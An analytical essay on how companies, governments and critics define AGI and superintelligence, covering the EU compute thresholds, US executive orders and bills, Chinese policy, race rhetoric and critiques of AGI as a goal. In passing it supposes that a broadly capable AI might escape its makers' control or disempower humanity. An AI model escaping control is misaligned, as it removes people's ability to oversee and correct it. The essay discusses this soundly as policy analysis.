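Altman and Brockman proposed a different limit on 30 November. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) describes it as an adjustable cap on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which developers would raise as they became more confident in their safety methods. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate as models crossed capability thresholds, but the proposal does not specify who would enforce this. Such a cap requires a common scale for human and machine intelligence, so it raises most of the same difficulties as defining AGI, even though the proposal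 does not use the term.

Amodei's earlier proposal, from June, needs no such scale. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. An evaluator can test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen without first deciding how intelligent the model is, although someone still has to choose how much help is too much.

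In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a rule with no capability threshold. The company with the top-ranked model could not use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else would have access to it. Howard does not want to slow AI down and offered the rule as a challenge to companies that say they do. The frontier could still advance under this rule, contrary to Howard's argument, because the second-placed company could use the best model to overtake the leader, and the two could then keep overtaking each other. The rule would also need an agreed ranking. If the ranking came from the ARC games, the choice of harness would determine whether the rule restricted OpenAI or Anthropic.

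## How governments define the goal and describe a race between states

A company can change its goal in a blog post. When a government puts a term like AGI into a law or an order, it can attach public money to it, or a duty that courts will enforce. Here are some official texts in order of date:

| Date | Text | Term | Definition | Money or duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Statement by China's Politburo | 通用人工智能 | None | Officials should value its development and guard against its risks |
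| August 2024 | EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model | Significant generality across a wide range of tasks | Documentation for all such models, safety duties for the largest |
| November 2024 | Advice from a US commission | AGI | At least human level in all cognitive domains | A national programme, if Congress agreed |
| August 2025 | China's "AI Plus" policy | AI | No threshold | Targets for how widely people use AI |
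| December 2025 | US defence act | AGI | A stage that future AI might reach | A Pentagon committee has to plan for it |
| September 2026 | US bill | Artificial superintelligence | At least human level across a broad range of tasks, or able to disempower humanity | A ban, with up to 20 years in prison |
| September 2026 | US executive order | Super Intelligence | Everything that US law already calls AI | Agencies have to use the name |

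Only the commission wanted to pay anyone to reach human level, and only the bill would punish them for it.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress but has no power to spend money. In November 2024, its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news service. The commission wanted AI, cloud and data-centre companies to get long contracts and the Pentagon to give the project national priority.

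The commission's definition sets two different standards for AGI. It would be as good as or better than people in all cognitive domains, and it would also "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task" (presumably a slip for "surpass"). A system that equalled people in every domain would meet only the first standard. If Congress had funded the programme, a contractor could have used that standard to claim success years before an auditor had to accept the claim.

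The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the Commission's report as calling the United States and China "neck and neck" in emerging technologies generally, with the leader varying by technology. That comparison does not show that China was close to AGI or that its government was trying to build it. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. This is a reason to use AI quickly and well, which is a different goal from building AGI first.

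### A planning committee and a policy of dominance

Congress took a much smaller step a year later in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee under some of its most senior officials. The committee has to prepare a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or reach AGI, and to follow what rival countries are doing. This puts AGI into American law as something to plan for, though the provision does not direct the Pentagon to build it.

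A planning committee does not need a precise threshold for AGI. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments choose observable triggers for revising their plans, such as AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or AI that automates more than half of AI research. Officials could test for the first without deciding whether the system is AGI, but to test for the second, they would need data that only the laboratories have.

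President Trump's orders concern AI as a whole. His January 2025 order, which CustomsMobile reproduces, makes it policy to "sustain and enhance America’s global AI dominance". The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025) adds the aim of having other countries adopt American AI. The order that launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, describes "a race for global technology dominance", as reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025).

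Dominance is a position relative to other countries, and "sustain" implies that the United States already held it. A race for dominance has no finish line, because a country that leads one year can trail the next.

The administration has used a narrower category when it wanted to supervise particular systems. A June 2026 order expands national security oversight of "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service describes this oversight as voluntary, with no formal licensing or requirement for advance approval.

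### Europe's general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act regulates the "general-purpose AI model", which must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The definition includes no comparison with people, so a model that writes worse than most adults can still qualify if it can do enough different things. European law therefore covers models for their generality, the quality that distinguished Musser's early language models from the pocket calculator.

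Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's 2025 guidelines use computing power as an indicator. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines make an exception for narrow systems, so a chess program isn't general-purpose even if its training passed that threshold. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to test it for dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

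A common approximation for language models is:

Calculations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²³ calculations, just over the first threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, a model with 100 billion parameters takes 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the second threshold, and one with 120 billion takes 1.08 × 10²⁵, which is above it. These two models would probably perform about equally well, but only the developer of the larger one would have the extra duties.

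The threshold is arbitrary, but a developer can work out in advance whether a model will exceed it, which nobody can do with a definition based on human equivalence. The drawback is that it measures an input, the computing power used in the original training, and so misses ability added by later training. Jared Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o1 showed that this can be a lot. The Commission can therefore change the threshold, and can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk. It can fine a developer who breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

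European leaders talk about a race too. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in Paris in February 2025 that the AI race was "far from being over" and that the frontier kept moving. However, the EU's AI Act sets no goal for that race. It regulates models as they appear and offers no reward for developing new ones.

### How AI became "Super Intelligence"

Trump announced "super intelligence" as his new name for AI at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026, as Walker reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (2026). He thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that researchers had already used the term for years to mean AI far beyond the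 best humans.

The name became official a week later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, found no sign of consultation in the order except a poll of Trump's followers on his social network. The poll offered only "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", not the old name, and about 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence".

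The White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order does not change existing laws, regulations, contracts or grants. The order takes its definition from an existing law, which covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment.

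Spam filters and Deep Blue both fit that definition, so the US government's term "Super Intelligence" covers systems that researchers call narrow AI, some of them decades old.

The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence to Congress. In early December, Giella (2026) still gave the borrowed definition in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. A new definition could matter much more than the name, because if Kratsios proposes to replace the definition of AI in existing laws, the change could affect research programmes and technical standards that depend on the current one.

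The White House justified the change by arguing that today's systems do much more than imitate human intelligence. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the renaming as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The timing is consistent with that description, since the employees' statement on pacing and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown had both come out that summer and autumn. But timing alone can't establish the motive, and Trump has renamed other things, including the Gulf of Mexico, without any such pressure.

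### The accord and the mixed vocabulary

On the day of the order, the leaders of six companies signed an accord with Trump. They included Amodei, Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang, the last two of whom had declared AGI earlier in the month. The accord was separate from the order (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Political Wire quotes a description of it as "morally binding", which in practice means no court can enforce it. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

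Trump also created a Super Intelligence task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

Agencies have mostly complied, but not consistently. Giella found that the State Department calls one programme its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then writes "AI" four times further down the page. The Department of Energy announced 12 projects to advance Super Intelligence in science, and half of them have "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey expects that organisations will have to use both terms, because state laws and private contracts will still use "AI" for systems that federal documents call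 SI.

### What the name does to the finish line

If Super Intelligence is all AI, it existed long before Trump's speech, and winning it cannot mean reaching it first. The president still treated it as something to win, but his definition sets no point at which someone has won. A company or country that spends more because it expects a decisive reward for being first cannot use this definition to work out when the reward would arrive.

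The name also reverses the usual sequence, in which superintelligence comes after AGI. The order does not change laws, so the defence act still refers to AGI. As a result, in federal language AGI is now an advanced kind of Super Intelligence that may not exist yet.

The day after Trump's speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their definition shifts the meaning of the term in the same direction, but less far. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call such a system AGI, and a prosecutor could argue that models already on sale qualify. The bill would also ban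 systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how they compare with people on ordinary tasks.

The wording matters most here, because an executive who misjudged what "a broad range" meant could go to prison for 20 years, and the company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". To decide such a case, a court would need comparisons with human performance, which were missing when Brockman declared the AGI era.

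Federal agencies now use "superintelligence" in a sense that includes spam filters, so a campaign against superintelligence could sound absurd to people who know only the new usage. Sinha argues more broadly that mythological language about AI, including "superintelligence", misdirects public concern and makes good regulation harder. Both effects are plausible, but the confusion documented so far is mostly in paperwork. Representative Ted Lieu has promised that Congress will reserve "SI" for frontier models that are close to the "high bar of super intelligence" or have reached it, which would restore a threshold but leave it undefined.

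Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk both used "superintelligence" in place of "AI" when they presented their companies' third-quarter results, according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. Meta had been using the term since 2025, so the executive order wasn't what led Zuckerberg to adopt it.

### One Chinese phrase with two meanings

Working out what the Chinese state is aiming for starts with translating the phrase 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), which combines 通用, "for general use", with the ordinary term for AI. It is the standard translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can equally mean "general-purpose AI", and Chinese writers also use it for the models that the EU regulates. The phrase could therefore refer to a machine with human-level ability or to something like ChatGPT.

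On 28 April 2023 the Politburo, the roughly two dozen people who lead the Chinese Communist Party, discussed the economy. The official summary included a short passage telling officials to value the development of 通用人工智能, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks. English accounts often translated the phrase as AGI. But ChatGPT had been released five months earlier and Chinese companies were hurrying to build their own chatbots, so the leaders may only have been endorsing that work.

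Local governments' plans mostly support the modest reading. In May 2023 the city of Beijing published 21 measures to promote 通用人工智能, mainly about computing power, training data, large language models and places to use them. Anhui province followed with a three-year plan. Officials were subsidising things that companies already knew how to build. However, the Beijing measures also encourage research on robots and brain-inspired systems as new paths to 通用人工智能, which suggests that it does not exist yet, so the document seems to use the phrase in both senses.

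The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence clearly does use the term in its name to mean AGI. Zhu Song-Chun founded the state-backed laboratory in 2020 after a long career in the United States. He thinks language models are the wrong approach because they need enormous amounts of data for fairly small tasks. He wants machines that learn many tasks from little data, guided by values of their own. In 2024 the institute presented Tong Tong, a simulated little girl who explores a virtual home and tidies it up without being told to. Zhu's views are closer to Chollet's and LeCun's than to those of the American companies that China is said to be racing.

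China's most important recent AI policy is the "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, published in August 2025. It aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The plan calls for the new generation of smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Because these targets measure adoption, China could meet them with systems far short of AGI, but not with an advanced system that stayed in a laboratory.

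### Whether the Chinese state is racing to AGI

The best evidence that China is pursuing AGI comes from institutions like Zhu's. In March 2023, as a member of a national advisory body, Zhu urged the government to treat AGI like the "two bombs, one satellite" programme, which gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. His proposal came 20 months before the similar American call for a Manhattan Project for AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have documented state support for brain-inspired and embodied AI, and argue that Americans who watch only language models could miss a Chinese route to AGI.

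Chinese companies are also open about the goal. DeepSeek says it is pursuing AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step toward superintelligence. These statements are better evidence of the companies' aims than of the Chinese government's, just as OpenAI's charter does not establish what the US government wants.

In China, Xi Jinping stressed self-reliance and practical applications when he led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. The AI Plus plan had the same emphasis. China's known state funding also looks small for a national race to AGI. A state-backed AI investment fund set up in January 2025 had about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), a tenth of what Microsoft alone planned to spend on data centres that year. But this comparison leaves out support through local subsidies and state-owned banks, such as the trillion yuan the Bank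 of China promised the AI industry over five years.

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge reviewed the case that the United States and China are racing to AGI or superintelligence, and found little evidence that the Chinese government was taking part. He accepts that China competes hard in AI. A 2017 national plan set the aim of making it the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But he distinguishes wanting a leading AI industry from staking the country's future on reaching AGI or superintelligence first.

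The public evidence favours his conclusion for the period he studied. Zhu's proposal does not outweigh that evidence, because Zhu was an adviser. Likewise, a Chinese analyst would have been wrong to read the US commission's report as American policy, since Congress created a committee rather than a Manhattan Project. But a secret programme would leave few public traces, and policy can change. The documents above all date from 2025 or earlier, before AI systems began to solve famous mathematical problems, and leaders who saw AI mainly as an industrial tool may have changed their minds since.

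### What talk of a race can do

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the rhetoric of a race can do harm even without a real race, by making people feel insecure and cutting short debate about what AI is for. They also warn that a real race can lead to carelessness about safety and possibly to conflict, and that if someone won it, power would be concentrated in the winner's hands. They suggest presenting AI as a shared project for the common good instead of a race. Their paper does not measure how often the rhetoric has these effects.

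The history of the Manhattan Project supports part of this argument. American and British scientists raced to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. Germany had given up on a large-scale bomb programme in 1942, and by late 1944 Allied investigators had good evidence that it had no bomb. The project continued even though the original reason for the race had gone, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have then left on grounds of conscience.

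Two studies have tested how far talk about AI fits the idea of a race. *Mainframes* (2020), by Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at the Georgetown centre, analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI published over seven years. The number that framed AI as a competition grew, but their share fell because the total number of articles grew faster. A reader who noticed only the articles about competition would think the frame was becoming dominant. The study ended before ChatGPT was released, so it doesn't show how common the frame is now.

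In *Is There an AI Cold War?* (2021), Joanna Bryson and Helena Malikova compared the common picture of a two-country contest with data on international AI patents and the market value of the companies that held them. They found that the picture exaggerated how far the United States and China stood apart from the rest of the world. Patents and market value are poor measures of who is closest to AGI, but people who describe a two-country race often rely on them.

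Neither study shows that the framing changes what governments do. Whether it could depends on what governments want, as a simple game illustrates. Suppose that one government values the possible outcomes as follows:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government goes slowly | 4 | 0 |
| Government races | 3 | 2 |

This government would most like both sides to go slowly, but it strongly wants to avoid being the only one that does. If it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is racing, its expected payoff is 3.2 from going slowly and 2.8 from racing, so it goes slowly. At 40 per cent, the payoffs are 2.4 and 2.6, so it races. It switches to racing when its estimate passes one in three. Speeches and reports that raise the estimate above that point can start a race that neither side wanted, and each side's preparations will then confirm the other's fears.

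If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma like the one between companies, and the framing makes no difference. People who believe that the first country to build AGI will gain a decisive advantage are in effect valuing racing alone at 5. Those who expect a hastily built AGI to escape its makers' control would value it at 3 or less.

### The case that the rivalry is real

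Many people in Washington would answer that the race does not depend on rhetoric. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The following month the Biden administration restricted the sale of the best AI chips to China. ChatGPT did not yet exist, and few politicians had mentioned AGI. China later restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two materials that chip makers need. Both countries' armed forces want AI for intelligence, planning and weapons, and would still want it if everyone stopped calling this a race.

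This argument is strong, within limits. AI that can break into computer networks is useful to a state whether or not it can also compose music, and a government has to prepare for what its rival could do as well as for its rival's stated aims. If DeepSeek or Alibaba built AGI, China could benefit even without an official AGI programme.

But it establishes a rivalry, which need not have a finish. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread new general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, and not always those that led in inventing them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany was ahead of the United States in much of chemistry, but the United States trained large numbers of ordinary engineers, spread mechanised production across many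 industries and became the leading economic power. On this view, the Chinese targets for everyday use of AI are a more serious challenge to the United States than Zhu's laboratory.

Ding's cases all concern technologies that could not improve themselves. If a country's first AGI could speed up AI research tenfold and its rival could not quickly copy it, the history of machine tools would be a poor guide. A government choosing between a plan based on Ding's argument and a Manhattan Project is therefore betting on whether this will happen.

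## The case against AGI as a research goal, and the replies

Some critics want researchers to stop pursuing AGI. They argue that people will never agree on what it is, and that the goal does harm in the meantime. A theory of why some disagreements about words never end long predates the term AGI.

### Essentially contested concepts

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) starts with two sentences about a painting. If one person says "This picture is painted in oils" and another says it is tempera, a chemist can settle the matter because both know what oil paint is. If they disagree about whether the picture is a work of art, a chemist can't help, because they disagree about what counts as art.

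Gallie illustrates the second kind of dispute with an imaginary skittles-like sport with no points or referees. One team bowls fast, another bowls straight and a third relies on spin. Each team's supporters call their team "the champions", and they argue about how the game should be played as well as who plays it best. More matches would not end the argument, but they still count as evidence. A superb display of fast bowling may convert a wavering supporter of another team and impress others who stay loyal. Gary Marcus reacted to GPT-6 Astra's success at the ARC games roughly as those loyal supporters would.

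This differs from ordinary vagueness. "Tall" is vague because no exact height separates tall people from the rest, but a club for tall people can choose one. The EU did much the same when it set a threshold for the number of calculations in its AI rules. Gallie accepted that essentially contested concepts are also vague, but drawing a line doesn't end the dispute over them, because any line favours what one side values. Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, finds the same pattern in medical education, where committees argue passionately about "professionalism" and rarely agree.

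Gallie set seven conditions for such a concept, and AGI meets most of them:

| Condition | Does AGI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The word credits something with a valued achievement | Mostly, although Gubrud used it in a warning |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, including breadth, skill, learning and autonomy |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes. Chollet puts efficient learning first, and OpenAI's charter puts paid work first |
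| New circumstances can change what counts, in ways nobody can predict | Yes. Many definitions dropped physical tasks |
| People know that others dispute their use of the word, and defend it | Researchers usually do, but many other people don't |
| All sides accept the authority of an original example | Doubtful |
| Competition between the uses helps to develop what that example achieved | Possibly |

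Gallie added the last two conditions to exclude "radically confused" words, where people think they are arguing about one thing but are discussing several. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, considers the shared example the key to the theory. The example can be fairly loose, and for democracy Gallie proposed a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality.

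The human mind is the obvious example of "intelligence", though Legg and Hutter deliberately left people out of their formula. The best example of "AGI" may be the research programme that began at Dartmouth, since many AGI researchers claim to be its true successors. But the profit test in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft has no connection with either example, and a lawyer applying it is doing something different from a psychologist measuring memory.

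Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, suggest that rival definitions of AGI may be "answers to different questions posed in the same word". They distinguish human-level intelligence, which means thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which means thinking by similar processes, and a machine could have either without the other.

"Intelligence" therefore fits Gallie's account well, while "AGI" fits it only in part. Some disputes about AGI would disappear if people said which question they were asking, but disputes about which abilities matter most would remain. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 paper by J. E. Aguilera Briones, also finds a partial fit and predicts that better evidence about what AI can do will not end the disagreement by itself.

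### Values inside the definitions

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) describe intelligence as a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. They accept this, but object that people who define AGI often present choices about what is worth building as purely technical.

Some of these choices are easy to miss. Morris and colleagues left physical tasks out of the DeepMind levels without explaining why, although checking whether a robot has made coffee is no harder than checking whether a program has written a good essay. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that language models already had the most important parts of AGI. Models then were bad at arithmetic and at sticking to facts, so the claim implied that these abilities mattered less than translating or writing code.

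Most definitions also compare one machine with one person. But people achieve a great deal through companies, universities and other groups, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared machines with the combined ability of humanity. Researchers who used that standard might build very different systems.

Many definitions treat intelligence as skill in reaching goals, whatever the goals are. By that standard, the machine in Bostrom's example that covers the world in paperclips could be extremely intelligent. If definitions also included judging which goals are worth pursuing, researchers might try to build machines that question their instructions. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how far one trusts the machine's judgment, and researchers can't settle that question with a benchmark.

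Graded definitions involve such choices too. Morris and colleagues wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that the best scale for one purpose may not be the best for another. For example, the ability to break into computer networks might count heavily on a scale of risk but only slightly on a scale of general ability.

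A definition of AGI can be useful even if it contains value judgments, as the word "healthy" is for doctors. The criticism is a good reason to state and defend the choices behind a definition, but a weaker reason to give up AGI as a research goal.

### Six traps and three recommendations

The same three researchers and 13 colleagues go further in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six traps that make it harder to choose good research goals and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

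The illusion of consensus arises when people share a word and assume they share a goal. In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, Toner gives the example of three people discussing AGI. One means OpenAI's o3 with some tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain.

They call the way vague goals lead to vague experiments "supercharging bad science". They cite a 2022 paper that reported evidence of "imagination" in a model that could link objects with their visual context. Such claims use a word for a human ability without establishing that the model has it.

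Researchers presume value-neutrality when they treat a social or ethical choice as a technical one. The group's example is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which looks purely mathematical but depends on a choice about how much weight to give each environment.

OpenAI's economic definition is one of the group's examples of a goal lottery, in which luck or incentives decide which goal researchers pursue. Another is the decades when researchers neglected deep learning while the AI industry invested in expert systems, programs that follow rules written by hand. Deep learning recovered partly because suitable chips happened to become available.

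Generality debt builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off hard decisions. For instance, engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, but they can't do this for a system advertised as able to act in any environment. The group lists eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, so even what developers are promising may be unclear.

Normalised exclusion means leaving out the people a system affects, or the experts who understand its use. Image recognition software from large technology companies labelled Black people as gorillas, and the problem was still occurring more than eight years after it became known.

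These examples show that the traps are real. They are weaker evidence that the goal of AGI causes them, since the image software was narrow AI and the boom in expert systems came before the term AGI existed. A better test would compare papers that invoke AGI with similar papers that don't. The group admits that it cannot rule out a version of the goal that avoids the traps.

The paper's first recommendation is to state specific goals, so that outsiders can tell whether researchers have met them. The second is to pursue many goals by many methods, which would mean dividing computing power more evenly instead of devoting most of it to AGI. The third is to give more people a say in choosing the goals, including users, data annotators, experts from other fields and people the systems affect.

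The group suggests that if the field must have a single goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. This goal is at least as open to dispute as AGI, and OpenAI already claims to pursue it. But it directs attention to whether a machine helps anyone, which a definition based only on ability leaves out.

### Who benefits from the word

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that the vagueness of AGI is convenient. They say AGI promises endless abundance while helping technology executives avoid accountability for the private and public money they receive. They also call claims about AGI a cover for abandoning the social contract, because a promise of future machines can replace help for people now. They cite Eric Schmidt's argument that we need not worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change.

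The quotations they collect are good evidence that powerful people use AGI in this way. It is harder to show that the promises change policy. Hanna and Bender say the promises helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025. But companies had an ordinary reason to dislike fifty sets of rules, and the Senate removed the ban 99 to 1. Belsunces Gonçalves's deep hype argument has a similar gap between what promoters say and why others act.

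Part of the essay is out of date. Hanna and Bender wrote that chatbots were good only at predicting words, and listed autonomous science among the inflated promises, but AI systems have since produced major mathematical proofs. Hanna and Bender had a stronger case when they objected to California governor Gavin Newsom's suggestion that AI could solve homelessness. More capable AI would not remove the main obstacles, which are a shortage of housing and political disagreement about paying for it.

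AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* extends the criticism to people who warn about AGI, because predictions of catastrophe also encourage belief in a machine with supreme powers. But a warning can have this effect and still be right. When someone profits from a claim, there is reason to check it carefully, which requires examining the machine as well as the speaker's interests.

### The argument from eugenics

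The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres criticize the pursuit of AGI on historical grounds. Their 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, argues that the values behind much of that pursuit come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which tried to "improve" humanity by controlling who had children. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of these movements look forward to people becoming, or creating, something greater than human.

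Some of the historical links are clear. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, and two years later he became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Ben Goertzel, who spread the term AGI, published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. Goertzel and his co-editor liked that "AGI" echoed psychology's g factor, and critics have long said that tests of general intelligence are racist and biased against disabled people.

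The goal also has other roots. The Dartmouth proposal was about simulating intelligence, and Gubrud used the term in a plea for arms control. Globaia, a website with notes on the paper, adds that many people working on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies. Gebru and Torres also claim that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. Establishing that would require comparing people who work on AGI with other engineers, because quotations from the movement's leading figures can't show how widespread the attitudes are.

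Even a complete history would not settle whether AGI is a good goal. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the idea of correlation, which statisticians now use to detect discrimination. But an idea's origin can show where to look for inherited mistakes. Eugenicists tended to assume that intelligence is a single quantity and that people with more of it are worth more. Legg and Hutter's formula ranks every agent on one scale, but it does not imply that agents with higher scores are worth more.

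Gebru and Torres's practical advice doesn't depend on this history. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety protocols. This would make testing easier, but it would rule out the general language models that people already use for thousands of unplanned purposes. A less drastic policy is to test general models for particular dangers, as EU law requires for the largest ones.

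### A distant goal

A goal can organise work before anyone has defined it exactly. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared pursuing AGI to a long drive, where the borders of the destination matter only as you get close. A driver going from Lisbon to the Alps can travel in the right direction for a day or more without knowing where the Alps begin.

Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a similar point by describing AGI as a "fuzzy cloud". When most AI programs did one job, such as filtering spam, the term was useful for pointing to something far more general. The term's early history supports her, since it brought together researchers who didn't agree on a definition.

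This defence gets weaker as AI improves. Toner thinks today's best systems are inside the cloud, past some definitions and well short of others. Because their abilities improved unevenly, years may separate meeting one definition from meeting the next. If those abilities had improved together, the systems would have met most definitions at about the same time, and the differences would hardly have mattered. Irving's comparison also implies that the borders start to matter once systems are inside the cloud.

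Graded definitions answer some of the complaints. "Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research", the paper that describes the six traps, grants that the DeepMind levels reduce the illusion of consensus, because Morris and colleagues separate disagreements about goals, predictions and risks. But it argues that a single goal still leaves less room for other goals, and that the term "AGI" attracts hype however carefully researchers define it. The first objection is stronger, because a better scale for AGI does not give computing power to researchers who need it for something else.

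People who warn about AI also need a name for systems with a broad range of abilities, and "AGI" is a short one. A system that can write software, persuade people and run a business might escape control in ways that a chess program could not.

AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) argues against using the label "AGI" as a warning of danger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write the newsletter, contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose success was obvious and whose effects were immediate. They argue that the danger from an AI system depends on both its ability and the power people give it, such as control over money or laboratories. A system might also count as AGI without being able to improve itself, or improve itself without counting as AGI, so a regulator worried about self-improvement would do better to test for it directly.

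Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses. This was wrong for at least Microsoft until its contract with OpenAI changed in April 2026.

### Four remedies

The remedies would have required different things of Greg Brockman when he launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era".

If everyone dropped the term "AGI", people could still announce an era of superintelligence, which would be no more informative. Toner accepts "superintelligence" as a rough name for AI far beyond today's because she thinks such AI is still distant. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* doubts that it is so distant in some fields, and the US government now uses "superintelligence" for all AI. Dropping "AGI" would change grant applications and company slogans, but it would make claims clearer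 only if a more exact term replaced it.

Naming specific capabilities would have required Brockman to make several separate claims. Toner suggests four milestones, each with its own consequence:

| Milestone | Why it would matter |
|---|---|
| AI that fully automates AI research | Progress might accelerate enormously |
| AI as adaptable as people | Many people might lose their jobs for good |
| AI that needs no humans for energy, chips or anything else | It could do without us |
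| AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration | People would have to treat it differently |

A government could prepare a different policy for each milestone, and a company could pass one without claiming to have reached the others. Specific predictions are also easier to prove wrong, which may be why speakers avoid them. Some vagueness would remain, though, because someone would still have to decide how to measure adaptability.

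The easiest remedy would be to require every AGI claim to state its definition and test. Journal editors, reporters and investors could insist on this without creating a new institution. Brockman would have had to name the tasks, the people he was comparing Astra with and the result. He could still have chosen an easy definition and correctly called Astra "Emerging AGI", but readers would have seen that models from 2024 also qualified. Todd says in *Do we already have AGI?* that definitions help us identify important concepts, so it would also be fair to ask a speaker why the chosen threshold matters.

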